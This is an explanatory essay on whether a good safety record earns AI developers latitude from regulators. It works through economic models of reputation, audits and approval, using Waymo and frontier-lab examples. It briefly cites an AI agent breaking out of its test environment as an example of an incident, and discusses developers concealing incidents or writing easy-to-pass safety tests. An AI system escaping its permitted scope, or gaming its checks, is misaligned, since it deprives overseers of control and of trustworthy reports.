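# Whether a good safety record earns AI developers more latitude from regulators, courts and the public

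## What a safety record is and what latitude means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test systems for safety before release, limit what users can do with them and sometimes hold a product back. One argument for spending time and money on safety is that it serves the company's own interest, because regulators, courts or the public will later let a developer with a good safety record do things they would refuse a company they trusted less, such as deploying a riskier or more capable system.

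Safety is expensive, so it matters whether a good safety record earns a company more latitude. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the costs of data collection, testing and research on social effects, and add that a company may lose its lead by taking its time. They warn that extra sales and avoided lawsuits may never make up for these losses. If later latitude does, even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful. Otherwise, the careful company is left with the losses, and a less careful rival may get to market first.

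The same paper, which all three wrote at OpenAI, contains perhaps the clearest statement of the claim, and it starts from the economics of product safety. Suppose a company knows how safe its product is, and customers can find out too, either before release or from the harm that follows. Customers who care about safety will then avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the company will also hurt its reputation and risk lawsuits and burdensome regulation. So a company that looks far enough ahead, and expects to deal with the same customers and regulators repeatedly, should come to see safety as in its own interest.

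Askell and colleagues doubt that the supposition about information holds for AI, because buyers can no more judge a complex model than passengers can judge aviation software. They also point out that some victims of an unsafe product never bought it. Their example is a possible brake fault that led to the recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018 and endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, but regulators have a reason to care about it, so a regulator's permission could in principle reward a kind of safety that the market does not.

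Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, put the claim in negative form. They write that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, want to avoid catastrophic failures that would hurt their reputations and provoke regulators, but that such incentives have serious limits. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers who document their safety practices can expect less legal risk and more certainty about regulation. Companies tend to act on the claim without stating it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis (driverless taxis), cited crash rates below human benchmarks when it asked to serve more of California in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). A week later, according to the company (Waymo, 2026), its chief safety officer took its safety data to a US Senate committee, where he was also to discuss national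 rules for automated vehicles.

Safety could also benefit an AI developer greatly even if it earned the developer no extra permissions. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider of AI models invests in safety because the firms that build on its models bear safety-related costs and will pay higher access fees for a safer model. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a reputation for safety probably attracts customers and talented staff. Arbel (2026), in AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes that governments reward safety with tax credits, public contracts and prestige.

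### Records, incidents and exposure

A safety record is the history of incidents, near misses and compliance that outsiders can attribute to a developer, relative to how much the developer has deployed. An incident is an event in which a deployed or tested system caused harm or acted outside its permitted scope. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) that breaks out of its test environment has therefore caused an incident, even if it damages nothing outside. A near miss is an event in which a safeguard or luck stopped a system just before it caused harm or left its permitted scope. Compliance includes whether the developer kept to the conditions of its permits and filed its reports.

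Outsiders can attribute to a developer only the incidents they know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. The company did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and it has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI puts this down at least partly to legal uncertainty about what developers must report. An outsider who counted only reported incidents would have undercounted. Near misses are even harder for outsiders to count, since often only the developer knows they happened.

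Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, such as miles driven or tasks run. A count of incidents means very little without it. Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across four US states in January 2026, and more than 10 million trips in California to date. One crash in that many trips is a much lower crash rate than one crash in a newcomer's first thousand trips.

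An audit is a check of a developer's claims or records by someone other than the developer. Investors are one group that might need one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and people are poor judges of their own skill, but the gap between the two figures is wide. These investors would like to reward safety but mostly doubt that they could recognise it. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers can gain from writing safety tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests is only a partial remedy, they note, because the outsiders may want to be hired again.

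### The forms of latitude

Latitude is permission that a developer would not otherwise have. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), developers and manufacturers in high-risk industries with mature risk management bear the burden of proving that their activities keep risk under control. Latitude lightens that burden or lets a developer do more after meeting it. Some of the examples below come from California's robotaxi permits, whose history appears in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

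- First permission: a regulator lets a company into a market at all, as the commission did in August 2023 when it allowed Waymo to charge for rides without a driver.
- Wider permission: a company already in the market may do more, as when Waymo added parts of Los Angeles in 2024.
- Faster review: the commission took eight months over Waymo's first application, and its staff decided the next one in six weeks.
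- Lighter inspection: an inspector visits a plant with clean reports every third year instead of every year.
- Self-certification: the developer declares that it meets a requirement and the regulator accepts the declaration. California's Department of Motor Vehicles relies in part on certifications from manufacturers.
- Milder sanction: the developer pays less when something goes wrong, for instance under the caps on liability tied to certification that Kierans and colleagues discuss.
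- Quicker return after a suspension: a government that has halted a product, as happened to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, lets a developer with a good record resume sooner.

A company can enjoy any of these forms of latitude without having earned it. California's shorter review, for example, is open to every licensed robotaxi operator that revises its passenger safety plan, whatever its history. Some proposals also scale duties by something other than conduct. In 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for obligations "proportionate to capabilities and risks" that would fall on the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. These would bind a frontier developer with a spotless record but not a startup with far less capable systems.

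### Record, product evidence and political standing

Discussions of trust in AI companies often fail to distinguish between a developer's record, the evidence for one product, and the developer's political standing. The record covers a company's past across everything it has deployed. Product evidence concerns a single system. Its fullest form is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats as evidence that one system is safe enough in one context, and distinguishes from policies that cover a whole organisation. Political standing is the goodwill or hostility towards a developer for reasons other than safety, such as the jobs it brings, its usefulness to the current government, and its alliances and disputes.

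A company's safety record may not match the safety of its product, since a careful company may train a model with an unforeseen dangerous ability and a careless one may sell something harmless. If regulators could test each product thoroughly, they would have little need to ask who made it, but the tests for frontier models are not that good. Arbel notes that scores on safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a model that is only more capable can appear safer. The record is therefore still of some use, and it also bears on risks that no test of a model would reveal. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, such as how it handles secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. How a company has managed these things in the past seems at least relevant to how it will manage them in the future.

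Political standing is the hardest of these to separate out, because a company rarely has to submit it in writing. Waymo's 2026 request is unusual because its file includes crash comparisons (record), a passenger safety plan for the new area and vehicle (product evidence) and 29 responses in support, including from chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving (standing). Decisions on frontier models can be much more opaque. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 commentary, predicted that the US government would refuse broad release to any model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos until some safety standard existed, but left open whether that standard would be public. When officials publish no criteria, an observer cannot tell whether a company got permission because of its safety or its political standing.

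### How much a record reveals

Suppose that careful developers have a serious incident in 1% of years and careless ones in 10%, and that an outsider who knows nothing else about a company thinks it is equally likely to be either kind. The numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is fairly general.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has the outsider compare how probable the observed record would be for each kind of developer. A careful developer gets through three years without an incident with probability 0.99³, or about 0.970. For a careless one the figure is 0.90³, or 0.729. The probability that a company with three clean years is careful is therefore

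0.970 / (0.970 + 0.729) ≈ 0.57.

Three years of good conduct have moved the outsider from 50% to 57%. A single year with an incident, starting again from 50%, gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.09.

An incident shifts the odds that a company is careful much more than a clean year does, because careless developers also have clean years nine times out of ten. Each clean year multiplies those odds by only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), while an incident divides them by 10, so it takes about 24 clean years to make up for one bad one. In Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), a Waymo representative said that "you can't just earn trust once and be done with it". On these numbers, trust is also slow to earn the first time.

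The same record is much stronger evidence when a company does more business. If each company did ten times as much business a year, with the same risk per unit of business, three clean years would raise the probability that a company is careful from 50% to about 95%. With a hundred times the business, careful developers would average about one incident a year and careless ones about ten. A year with exactly one incident would then leave the outsider more than 99% sure that the company was careful. The Waymo representative made a related complaint to Axios, that regulators may hear of a single mishap through social media and miss the aggregate performance. A company with millions of trips can reasonably make this complaint, but a few hundred trips are too few for aggregate performance to show much.

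Concealment makes a good record weaker evidence but leaves a bad one just as damaging. If only half of all incidents come to light, three apparently clean years raise the outsider's confidence in the developer from 50% to only 53%, while a visible incident still lowers it to 9%. If careless developers are also better at hiding incidents, a clean record is worth even less. The example also overstates the value of a record by assuming that a developer stays the same from year to year. If a company has changed its leadership or moved from chatbots to autonomous agents, its record describes something slightly different from what it now asks permission to do.

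### What would count as evidence

A change in belief does not always change a decision. Suppose a regulator approves any developer it thinks is at least 55% likely to be careful. In the original example, three clean years then move a developer from refusal to approval. If the threshold is 90%, the developer is still refused after three clean years. If it is 40%, a newcomer with no record is approved too, though an incident would disqualify either developer.

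For this reason, a list of well-behaved companies with generous permits proves little. US regulators opened investigations in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. California approved the company's wider service that August, but the commission's staff considered only whether the passenger safety plan met the rules. A much worse crash record might have made no difference to them, so the approval doesn't show that a strong record outweighed the crash. Fast processing can mislead too, because a regulator may handle a firm's papers quickly after dealing with it for years, whether the firm's record is good or bad.

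Better evidence that a safety record earned a developer latitude comes from a rule that makes a permission conditional on the record, or from comparing how a regulator treats the same request from two developers with similar products and different records. Comparing one developer's treatment before and after an incident can also provide it, provided that little else changed. Each helps show whether a decision would have been different if the developer's record had been worse, which nobody can observe directly.

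## Models of the developer: when the prospect of latitude pays for safety

A developer decides how much to spend on safety before it knows how a regulator will respond. The prospect of latitude can change that decision only if the developer expects the regulator to notice a better record and reward it. Economists have studied the same kind of decision in employees, who work hard today partly because future employers will infer their quality from the results and reward them for it. They call this incentive career concerns. Bengt Holmström's standard model dates from 1982 and appeared in a journal in 1999. It needs few changes to fit an AI developer and its regulator.

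### Holmström's model

Suppose a developer operates for a year, after which a regulator looks at its safety record and decides how much latitude to grant. Score the record so that higher is safer, for example by counting incidents per million tasks and reversing the sign. Then

record = quality + effort + noise.

Quality is the developer's lasting ability to run its systems safely, effort is what it puts into safety this year, and noise is luck, such as whether a hacker happened to find a flaw. The regulator sees only the sum of the three. Holmström assumes that neither the regulator nor the developer knows the quality at the start. This is plausible even for the developer, because a company that has never run a fleet of autonomous agents can't be sure how well it will do it.

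Both sides start with the same belief about quality, a bell curve with precision h₀. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high h₀ means that the regulator already knows the developer well. The noise has precision hₑ. After seeing the record, the regulator subtracts the effort it expected and averages the remainder with its old estimate, weighting each by its precision:

new estimate = [h₀ × old estimate + hₑ × (record − expected effort)] / (h₀ + hₑ)

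One more unit of effort raises the record by one unit, and so raises the new estimate by hₑ/(h₀ + hₑ). Call this fraction the weight on the record. Let V be the value to the developer of the latitude that one more unit of estimated quality brings, and δ the discount factor, which is what a dollar next year is worth today. The developer adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

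marginal cost of effort = δ · V · hₑ/(h₀ + hₑ)

The regulator can work this out too, so the developer can't fool it. Say the regulator's old estimate of quality is 10, the weight on the record is 0.5, and the condition gives an effort of 3. The regulator expects a record of 13, and if it sees 13, its estimate stays at 10. If the developer cut its effort to 2, its record would average 12, and the regulator, still subtracting 3 for effort, would lower its estimate to 9.5. The developer keeps its effort at 3 to avoid that drop in the estimate.

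On average, developers in this model get no more latitude than they would have had if none of them had made an effort on safety. They pay for that effort, and the public gets safer products. Much of the effort goes into keeping latitude that a developer would otherwise lose, so it is only partly true that safety earns latitude. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and clarified its assumptions, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

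Everything on the right-hand side scales with V, whose size the model does not determine. If officials decide on other grounds, such as a company's political standing, V is close to zero and the record hardly matters. The discount factor matters in the same way, since a developer that expects the race for market share to be over within a year will place little value on a permit it might get in three years.

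### What an audit buys

If h₀ is 1 and hₑ is 0.25, 1 or 4, the weight on the record is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, respectively. If one unit of estimated quality brings latitude worth $100 million and δ is 0.9, the developer will pay up to $18 million, $45 million or $72 million for its last unit of effort.

Auditors can raise hₑ by checking that a developer counts every incident, and counts the same way each year, so that less of the variation in its record comes from luck or sloppy bookkeeping. More exposure also helps, since four times as many comparable miles or tasks give roughly four times the precision. But the returns diminish. Raising hₑ from 0.25 to 1 adds 0.3 to the weight, and so does raising it from 1 to 4, which takes four times as much extra precision.

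The effect of an audit depends on what the auditors examine. If they assess the developer's staff and procedures before the year begins and tell the regulator how good they are, that raises h₀ instead. If h₀ goes from 1 to 4 while hₑ stays at 1, the weight on the record falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because the regulator has less left to learn from it. An auditor who certified exactly how much effort the developer had made would remove the incentive altogether, because the regulator would subtract the true figure and extra effort could no longer change its estimate. The regulator could then require the effort as a condition of the permit, which may well be a better policy but doesn't rely on reputation.

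"Effort" in the model is anything that improves the record, including hiding incidents. Even if the regulator expects some hiding and allows for it, the developer will still hide incidents, for the same reason that it makes an effort in the example. If hiding incidents is easier than being careful, a larger V could lead to more concealment and very little extra safety. Holmström found that career motives can do harm as well as good, depending on how closely the manager's interest matches the firm's. Audits may therefore be more useful than the numbers above indicate, because they make hiding harder as well as reducing noise. This depends on auditors being independent enough to report what they find, which is a question for field evidence.

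Precision is also likely to be lowest for the harms people fear most. A year's record can give a lot of evidence about small errors that happen thousands of times a day, but almost none about a disaster that a careless developer would cause once in fifty years. A developer that followed the condition above would work hard to prevent the small errors and do little to prevent the disaster, unless the regulator also counted near misses or other early signs of it.

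### Comparison with other developers

Some luck affects every developer at once. For example, the discovery of a new way around language models' safeguards can give the whole industry a bad year. Suppose this shared noise has a variance of 3 and each developer's private noise has a variance of 1. A regulator that looks at one developer alone faces a total noise variance of 4, which gives a precision of 0.25 and a weight of 0.2. If it can also see the records of many similar developers, it can use their average to work out how bad the year was and subtract the shared noise. That leaves a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so comparison strengthens the incentive as much as a fourfold increase in precision would.

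A few peers are enough to get most of this gain. If the peers' quality and private noise vary as much as the developer's own, one peer raises the weight from 0.2 to about 0.31 and five raise it to about 0.42. This is encouraging because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but it assumes that they record incidents in the same way and that each developer's quality is independent of the others'.

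Comparison can weaken effort if that last assumption fails. In *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2024) imagines a manager who hires two people of identical but unknown ability and promises to report only the difference between their results to future employers. Their ability cancels out, so neither has any reason to work. The problem is milder when the observer sees both records in full. With every variance set to 1, Yildirim's formula gives a person's own record a weight of 1/2 if the two abilities are unrelated and 1/3 if they are identical, because the observer now learns about each person partly from the other.

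Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in broadly similar ways, so both their quality and their luck may well be correlated. Yildirim finds that correlated noise favours comparison, as in the example with the bad year. A regulator would need some idea of which correlation is stronger to know whether comparing developers makes them more careful.

### Why the incentive fades

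A regulator that has watched a developer for ten years learns little from one more year. With h₀ and hₑ both at 1, the weight on the newest record is 1/2 after one year, 1/3 after two and 1/11 after ten. If the developer cares only about the next decision, its incentive shrinks at the same rate. The advantage of a well-audited record shrinks too. In the first year, a record with precision 4 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with precision 0.25 gets 0.2. By the tenth year, the weights are 0.10 and 0.07.

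Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2004) start from a different assumption and reach a bleaker conclusion in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. They suppose that a long-lived player either is committed to one course of action or does whatever pays. Here, that means a developer is either always careful or careful only when it pays. In their illustrative game, the player always gains one point by being careless and two points by being treated leniently rather than strictly. The other side prefers to be lenient only if it thinks care is more likely than not.

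At first the opportunistic developer does well by imitating the committed one. But as the regulator grows more convinced, each new piece of evidence moves its belief less, until a single lapse does the developer almost no harm. The developer then lapses now and then, and the evidence accumulates until the regulator almost certainly learns which type it is dealing with. Perfect monitoring could prevent this, since the first lapse would expose the developer and bring punishment. Better but still imperfect monitoring would not, because the theorem covers any system in which careful and careless conduct can each produce every observation. The theorem gives no timescale, however, and a reputation might remain useful for decades before it wears away.

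Cripps and his co-authors suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type. Holmström's model can include this by letting quality drift. If quality shifts at random each year with a variance of 0.5, and h₀ and hₑ are both 1, the drift restores exactly as much of the regulator's uncertainty between records as each record removes, and the weight on the newest record stays at 0.5 indefinitely. AI developers change enough from year to year to make some drift plausible, though the drift that maintains the incentive also makes older records count for less.

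### Accidents and successes

In Holmström's model, effort improves only one year's record. Much safety work lasts longer. A system for monitoring agents, for example, keeps catching problems after it is built. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010; published in *Econometrica* in 2013) models a firm whose past investments determine whether its product is of high or low quality. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality. They learn from occasional events, and the firm's reputation is the probability they assign to high quality. The firm earns more as its reputation rises, and one can read those earnings as latitude.

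The least trusted developers have the most reason to invest in safety when regulators learn from successes, while the most trusted have the most reason when regulators learn from accidents. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a developer's latitude is worth $100 million times its reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. A success that only a high-quality developer can achieve raises the developer's reputation to 1, which is worth $80 million to a developer with a reputation of 0.2 but only $10 million to one at 0.9. An accident that only a low-quality developer can have drops the reputation to 0, which costs the first developer $20 million and the second $90 million.

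Safety records consist mostly of accidents, so this result seems encouraging about established developers but discouraging about those that have already failed. In the version of the model with accidents, customers expect a disgraced firm to stop investing, which keeps its reputation at the bottom. Because its reputation can't fall any further, the firm does stop. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn note that this fits a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which sellers who received one negative comment became more likely to receive another and more likely to leave.

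That result depends on an accident being proof of low quality, but careful developers have accidents too. In that case, if investment is cheap enough, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find an equilibrium with the opposite pattern, in which firms with poor reputations work to recover and the most trusted ones relax. Whether firms can still get stuck with a poor reputation depends on whether it has some chance of rising even while everyone assumes they have given up. A long enough run without accidents might provide that chance, and so might a demanding outside test that a suspended developer could pass. A regulator's terms for lifting a suspension may therefore strongly affect how the developer behaves during it.

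Relying on successes has its own weakness. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models firms that build reputations through public breakthroughs and are unsure of their own quality. In the model, investment rises for a time after a breakthrough and then falls, and a firm that goes too long without another eventually leaves the market.

### Permits with a threshold

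Holmström's condition assumes that latitude grows smoothly with the regulator's estimate, but many permits are simply granted or refused. Extra effort then matters only if it might carry the estimate across the line. At the start of the year nobody knows what the regulator's next estimate will be. From the developer's point of view it follows a bell curve centred on the current estimate, with a variance equal to the weight on the record divided by h₀. If the permit is worth P, the condition becomes

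marginal cost of effort = δ · P · weight on the record · density of the new estimate at the threshold.

The table shows the most a developer would pay for its last unit of effort when the permit is worth $100 million, δ is 0.9 and h₀ is 1. Distance is the gap between the regulator's current estimate and the threshold, in either direction.

| Precision of the record (hₑ) | At the threshold | 1 unit away | 2 units away |
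|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $16 million | $1.3 million | almost nothing |
| 1 | $25 million | $9 million | $0.5 million |
| 4 | $32 million | $17 million | $2.6 million |

A developer two units below the permit threshold is unlikely to get a permit, and one two units above it is unlikely to lose one, so neither has much reason to try harder. Raising audit precision from 1 to 4 increases the incentive at the threshold by about a quarter, but it multiplies the incentive two units away by more than five. When a permit is all or nothing, audits therefore matter most for developers far from the threshold.

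When accidents are possible, the incentive to invest may be stronger on one side of the threshold than the other. In some of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's equilibria, the firms with the strongest reason to invest are just above the point at which firms give up, where one more failure would push them past it. Where a regulator sets the threshold depends on its own incentives, which Daniel Carpenter has modelled for drug approval. But a regulator that wants to motivate most developers could divide a permit into many small steps, such as one district or one capability at a time, so that few developers are ever far from the next threshold.

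### When an industry shares one reputation

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator can see each developer's own record. If it can see only the average for an industry of five developers whose quality and luck are unrelated, one developer's extra unit of effort raises that average by only a fifth of a unit. With h₀ and hₑ both at 1, the effect on the regulator's estimate of that developer falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The other four developers get the rest of the benefit, so each developer has a reason to leave the work to others.

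In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), Tirole studies the more realistic case in which outsiders have only partial information about each member of a group. His main example is corruption. An employer wants to give important work only to people who are likely to be honest. It has some chance of discovering a person's past dishonesty, and it uses what it knows about the group to judge what it can't observe about the person. Some people are always honest, some never are, and the rest are honest if keeping a clean record is worthwhile for them.

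One bad period can then do permanent damage. The people who cheated in it have spoiled their records and have less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but employers can't tell them from their elders and distrust them as well. If the distrust lasts long enough, the newcomers also have too little to gain from honesty, so they cheat and pass the bad reputation on. A crackdown that lasts a single period doesn't help in Tirole's example, because employers change their minds only after some minimum number of honest periods. He presents this as an example and offers no general proof that reputations fall faster than they recover.

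A careful newcomer in AI might likewise face strict treatment because of incidents at older companies, and might reasonably conclude that care is wasted. The severity of this problem depends largely on how well outsiders can tell which company was responsible for an incident. Tirole points out that group reputation would have no role if outsiders could see each member's past perfectly. Incident reports that name the developer let outsiders see more of each company's past. Anonymous reports may be useful to engineers, but they don't strengthen any one company's incentive to be careful.

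Sharing credit helps in one special case. Yildirim finds that when an observer already knows someone well, a rating that gives that person a little credit for a similar colleague's results can increase effort. The gain is small. If the two have identical quality with variance 1, and noise has variance 4, the best such rating raises the effect of a unit of effort from 0.20 to about 0.22. The gain also disappears if the observer sees the separate records, so a regulator that collects individual incident reports cannot get it.

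### Costly signals and paying customers

A new developer has no record and may not want to wait years for one. It could instead do something that a careless developer would find too expensive to copy. Michael Spence described this idea, called costly signalling, in a 1973 paper on education and hiring. In his model, unlike Holmström's, people know their own quality from the start. Employers can learn about people's ability from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, if able people find it easier to get than others do.

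A promise to pay for accidents could work in this way. Suppose again that a careful developer has a serious incident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%, and that each knows which it is. Promising to pay $500 million for every serious incident costs the careful developer an average of $5 million a year and the careless one $50 million. If the latitude on offer is worth $20 million a year, only the careful developer will make the promise, so the regulator can tell at once which developer is careful. But if the careless developer has only $100 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, the promise costs it at most $10 million a year. It will then promise too, and the regulator won't be able to tell them apart by their promises.

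A glossy safety report costs careful and careless developers about the same, so a regulator learns very little from one, however expensive it is. A signal can also be pure waste, as when a developer delays a harmless product for months to look careful. Effort in Holmström's model at least makes this year's systems safer.

Customers can also reward safety, as they do through access fees in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same language model to deal with travellers, and they suffer if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers.

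The provider's investment makes the AI model safer for every agency, but bargaining gives the provider only part of the value it creates, so it may invest less than the industry as a whole would want. When it invests more, the agencies cut back their own safety training, though never by enough to reduce the total. In the customer model, an audit enforces a minimum level of safety, which directly raises investment if the minimum is above the level the provider would otherwise choose. In Holmström's model, an audit gives the regulator a clearer view of the record. The customer model also limits how strict the regulator can be, since a provider may leave the market if the minimum is too high.

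In the main version of the customer model, the provider may invest in safety even though it bears no liability and loses no reputation when something goes wrong. A developer could recover heavy spending on safety through fees, so such spending is weak evidence that it expects latitude in return. Together, fees and the prospect of latitude may well give developers more reason to prevent everyday errors such as bad advice and offensive replies, but the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

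## Models of the regulator: how a known record changes an approval

Holmström's model leaves open how much latitude a regulator will give in return for a better record. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, looks at approval from the regulator's side, with drugs as his main example. He finds that large, long-established companies would get quicker approvals even from a regulator that had no favourites and wasn't under the industry's control. This is partly because the regulator knows them better, whether or not it thinks well of them.

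### When a regulator stops waiting

A company submits a product whose danger, meaning the rate at which it would harm people, nobody knows exactly. The regulator watches trials in which the product sometimes harms someone. By time t the total observed harm is

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the true danger, σ sets the amount of noise, and z(t) is random with mean zero and variance t. Before the trials, the regulator's belief about the danger is a bell curve with mean m and variance s. After a total harm of x by time t, its belief becomes

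estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

remaining uncertainty S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

This is the same kind of weighted average as in Holmström's model, except that evidence keeps arriving until the regulator decides it has enough. Suppose the regulator expects a danger of 10 with a variance of 2, σ² is 1 when time is measured in years, and the first year of trials produces a total harm of 7. The estimate falls to (5 + 7)/(0.5 + 1) = 8, and the variance falls from 2 to 0.67.

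A regulator that approves a product gains a political payoff A, because patients and companies stop pressing for it. The regulator also loses some of its reputation for protecting the public, at a rate equal to the product's danger, μ. At a discount rate of r, the present value of these losses is μ/r. A regulator that knew μ would therefore approve any product with a danger below the break-even level, rA.

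In practice the regulator doesn't know μ, and it can't take an approval back without loss. Carpenter treats approval as irreversible even where the law allows a recall. By the time a product has done enough harm to justify a recall, observers have already concluded that the regulator made a mistake. So the regulator doesn't approve as soon as the estimate drops below break-even. It holds out for a lower figure, the barrier:

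barrier = rA − F″ · S(t)²/2σ²

F is the value of continuing the review at a given estimate of danger, and F″ is its curvature. The whole term after the minus sign is the regulator's gain from waiting for more evidence. It is large early in a review and shrinks as uncertainty falls, so the barrier rises towards break-even. In one proof, Carpenter uses S(t)² alone for this term, and the examples here do the same. With a break-even level of 8.5, the barrier after a year is about 8.06. The estimate of 8 is just below that, so the regulator approves.

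The regulator in this model never formally rejects a product, but some products never reach the barrier for approval. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could call a drug "not approvable" and still let the company send more data.

### The advantage of being known

Carpenter then splits the danger into a part specific to the product and a part shared by all the firm's products. The firm's part averages zero across the industry, with a variance of 1, and a positive value means the firm is more dangerous than average. The regulator learns about it from earlier submissions. For a firm with M approved products and none pending, the uncertainty about the firm's part is 1/(1 + M). If the product's part also has a variance of 1, the regulator's total uncertainty starts at 2 for a newcomer and 1.2 for a firm with four approved products.

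According to his Proposition 5, if two firms are equally safe, the one with more earlier submissions can expect a shorter wait for any product that wins approval. Suppose the regulator expects a danger of 8.3 from both firms and the trials keep showing exactly 8.3. The estimates never move, but the barrier rises faster for the familiar firm because there is less left to learn. It reaches 8.3 after about 17 months for the familiar firm and 21 months for the newcomer. The regulator thinks equally well of both, so the four months are due to familiarity alone. (If the regulator instead judges its uncertainty by how scattered a firm's results have been, a very surprising product can lengthen the next review.)

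Under Corollary 5.1, even a familiar firm with a worse safety reputation than average can win approval before an unknown firm whose product has identical trial results, provided its reputation is not too bad. That limit tightens as reviews get longer. The table applies the corollary's formula to the firm with four approved products.

| Time until the newcomer's approval | Highest estimated firm danger at which the familiar firm is still first | Share of firms safer than that |
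|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.16 | 88% |
| 1 year | 0.29 | 62% |
| 4 years | 0.03 | 51% |

If reviews are short, even a known firm in the most dangerous eighth of the industry could beat an unknown competitor, but the advantage of being known almost disappears if reviews last for years.

These results are probably less general than they look, because a regulator that knows a firm well should also be slower to change its mind about that firm's products. In the first example, a year of good trials brought the newcomer's estimate down from 10 to 8. For a familiar firm of average reputation, the same trials bring it down only to 8.36, still above that firm's barrier of 8.20, so the newcomer wins approval first. Familiarity helps when the regulator already expects the product to be about safe enough, but it can delay approval when good trials have to overturn a poor expectation. Carpenter discusses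 a related warning from the economist Avinash Dixit, that less noise doesn't always mean an earlier decision, but his proof doesn't address this problem.

### Reading a quick approval

A long, good record lowers both the regulator's estimate of a firm's danger and the regulator's uncertainty about the firm, but only the first effect rewards safety. If an established developer gets a permit in half the usual time, the speed alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Comparing firms with different safety histories is a fair test only if they have dealt with the regulator equally often.

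Carpenter mainly wanted to distinguish familiarity from capture, the theory that large firms get their way because they control the regulator. If familiarity is the cause, large firms' advantage should shrink or disappear in statistical studies of drug approval that account for the number of earlier submissions. His explanation also differs from Mary Olson's suggestion that the FDA treats a firm's size and experience as signs of a good product, because he expects familiar firms to win approval faster even when the products are equally good.

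A regulator may also approve a drug quickly because it is the first for a disease. In the model, patients who already have a treatment stop lobbying for a new one. If the first drug cures 60% of patients, a second that is equally good can cure only 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the original group. The regulator gains less from approving later drugs, so they can face longer reviews even when they are somewhat better. Large firms benefit most because they tend to enter new markets first. An AI developer that is first to offer something people badly want might likewise get permission quickly, whatever its record.

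### Developers that choose when to apply

In the 2004 model, products arrive at a steady rate whatever the regulator does. A real company decides when to apply and knows things about its product that the regulator doesn't. In Carpenter and Ting's 2007 article, *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a company can run up to two public tests before it applies or gives up. The company is one of two types, and only it knows which.

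Suppose the better kind of company expects its product to succeed in 33% of trials, as if it had already seen two successes in six, and the worse kind expects 17%, as if it had seen one in six. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 35%. After one public success, the two expectations rise to 43% and 29%, so only the better kind meets the standard. If fewer than about 29% of companies are of the better kind, the regulator can't approve every company that has one success. It also can't rely on the worse kind not to apply, since they would all apply if it approved every application.

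If applying costs enough more than testing, one possible outcome is that the better kind of company applies at once, while the worse kind sometimes applies and sometimes tests again. The regulator refuses applications at random, just often enough to make the worse kind indifferent between applying and testing again. With these numbers, 55% of the applications come from companies below the standard. The regulator approves some bad products and refuses some good ones, even though everyone behaves rationally.

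The cost of testing also affects who gets approval. When another test is expensive, the worse kind of company is more tempted to apply early, so the regulator has to refuse more often. Mistaken approvals after little testing are therefore more common among companies that can test cheaply, usually the large ones. After a lot of testing, mistaken approvals are more common among companies for which testing is expensive, because a company that has paid heavily to continue must be fairly confident, and the regulator approves it more readily. None of these companies has an earlier record, so a difference in approval rates between large and small developers could have nothing to do with past safety.

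### Regulators that avoid complaints

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models an official who wants to make good decisions but also wants outsiders, such as future employers, to think she is able. The paper's example is electricity price regulation. The utility knows whether its costs have fallen, but the official gets only a hint, which is more accurate if she is able. She can be tough and open a price review, or be generous and leave prices alone.

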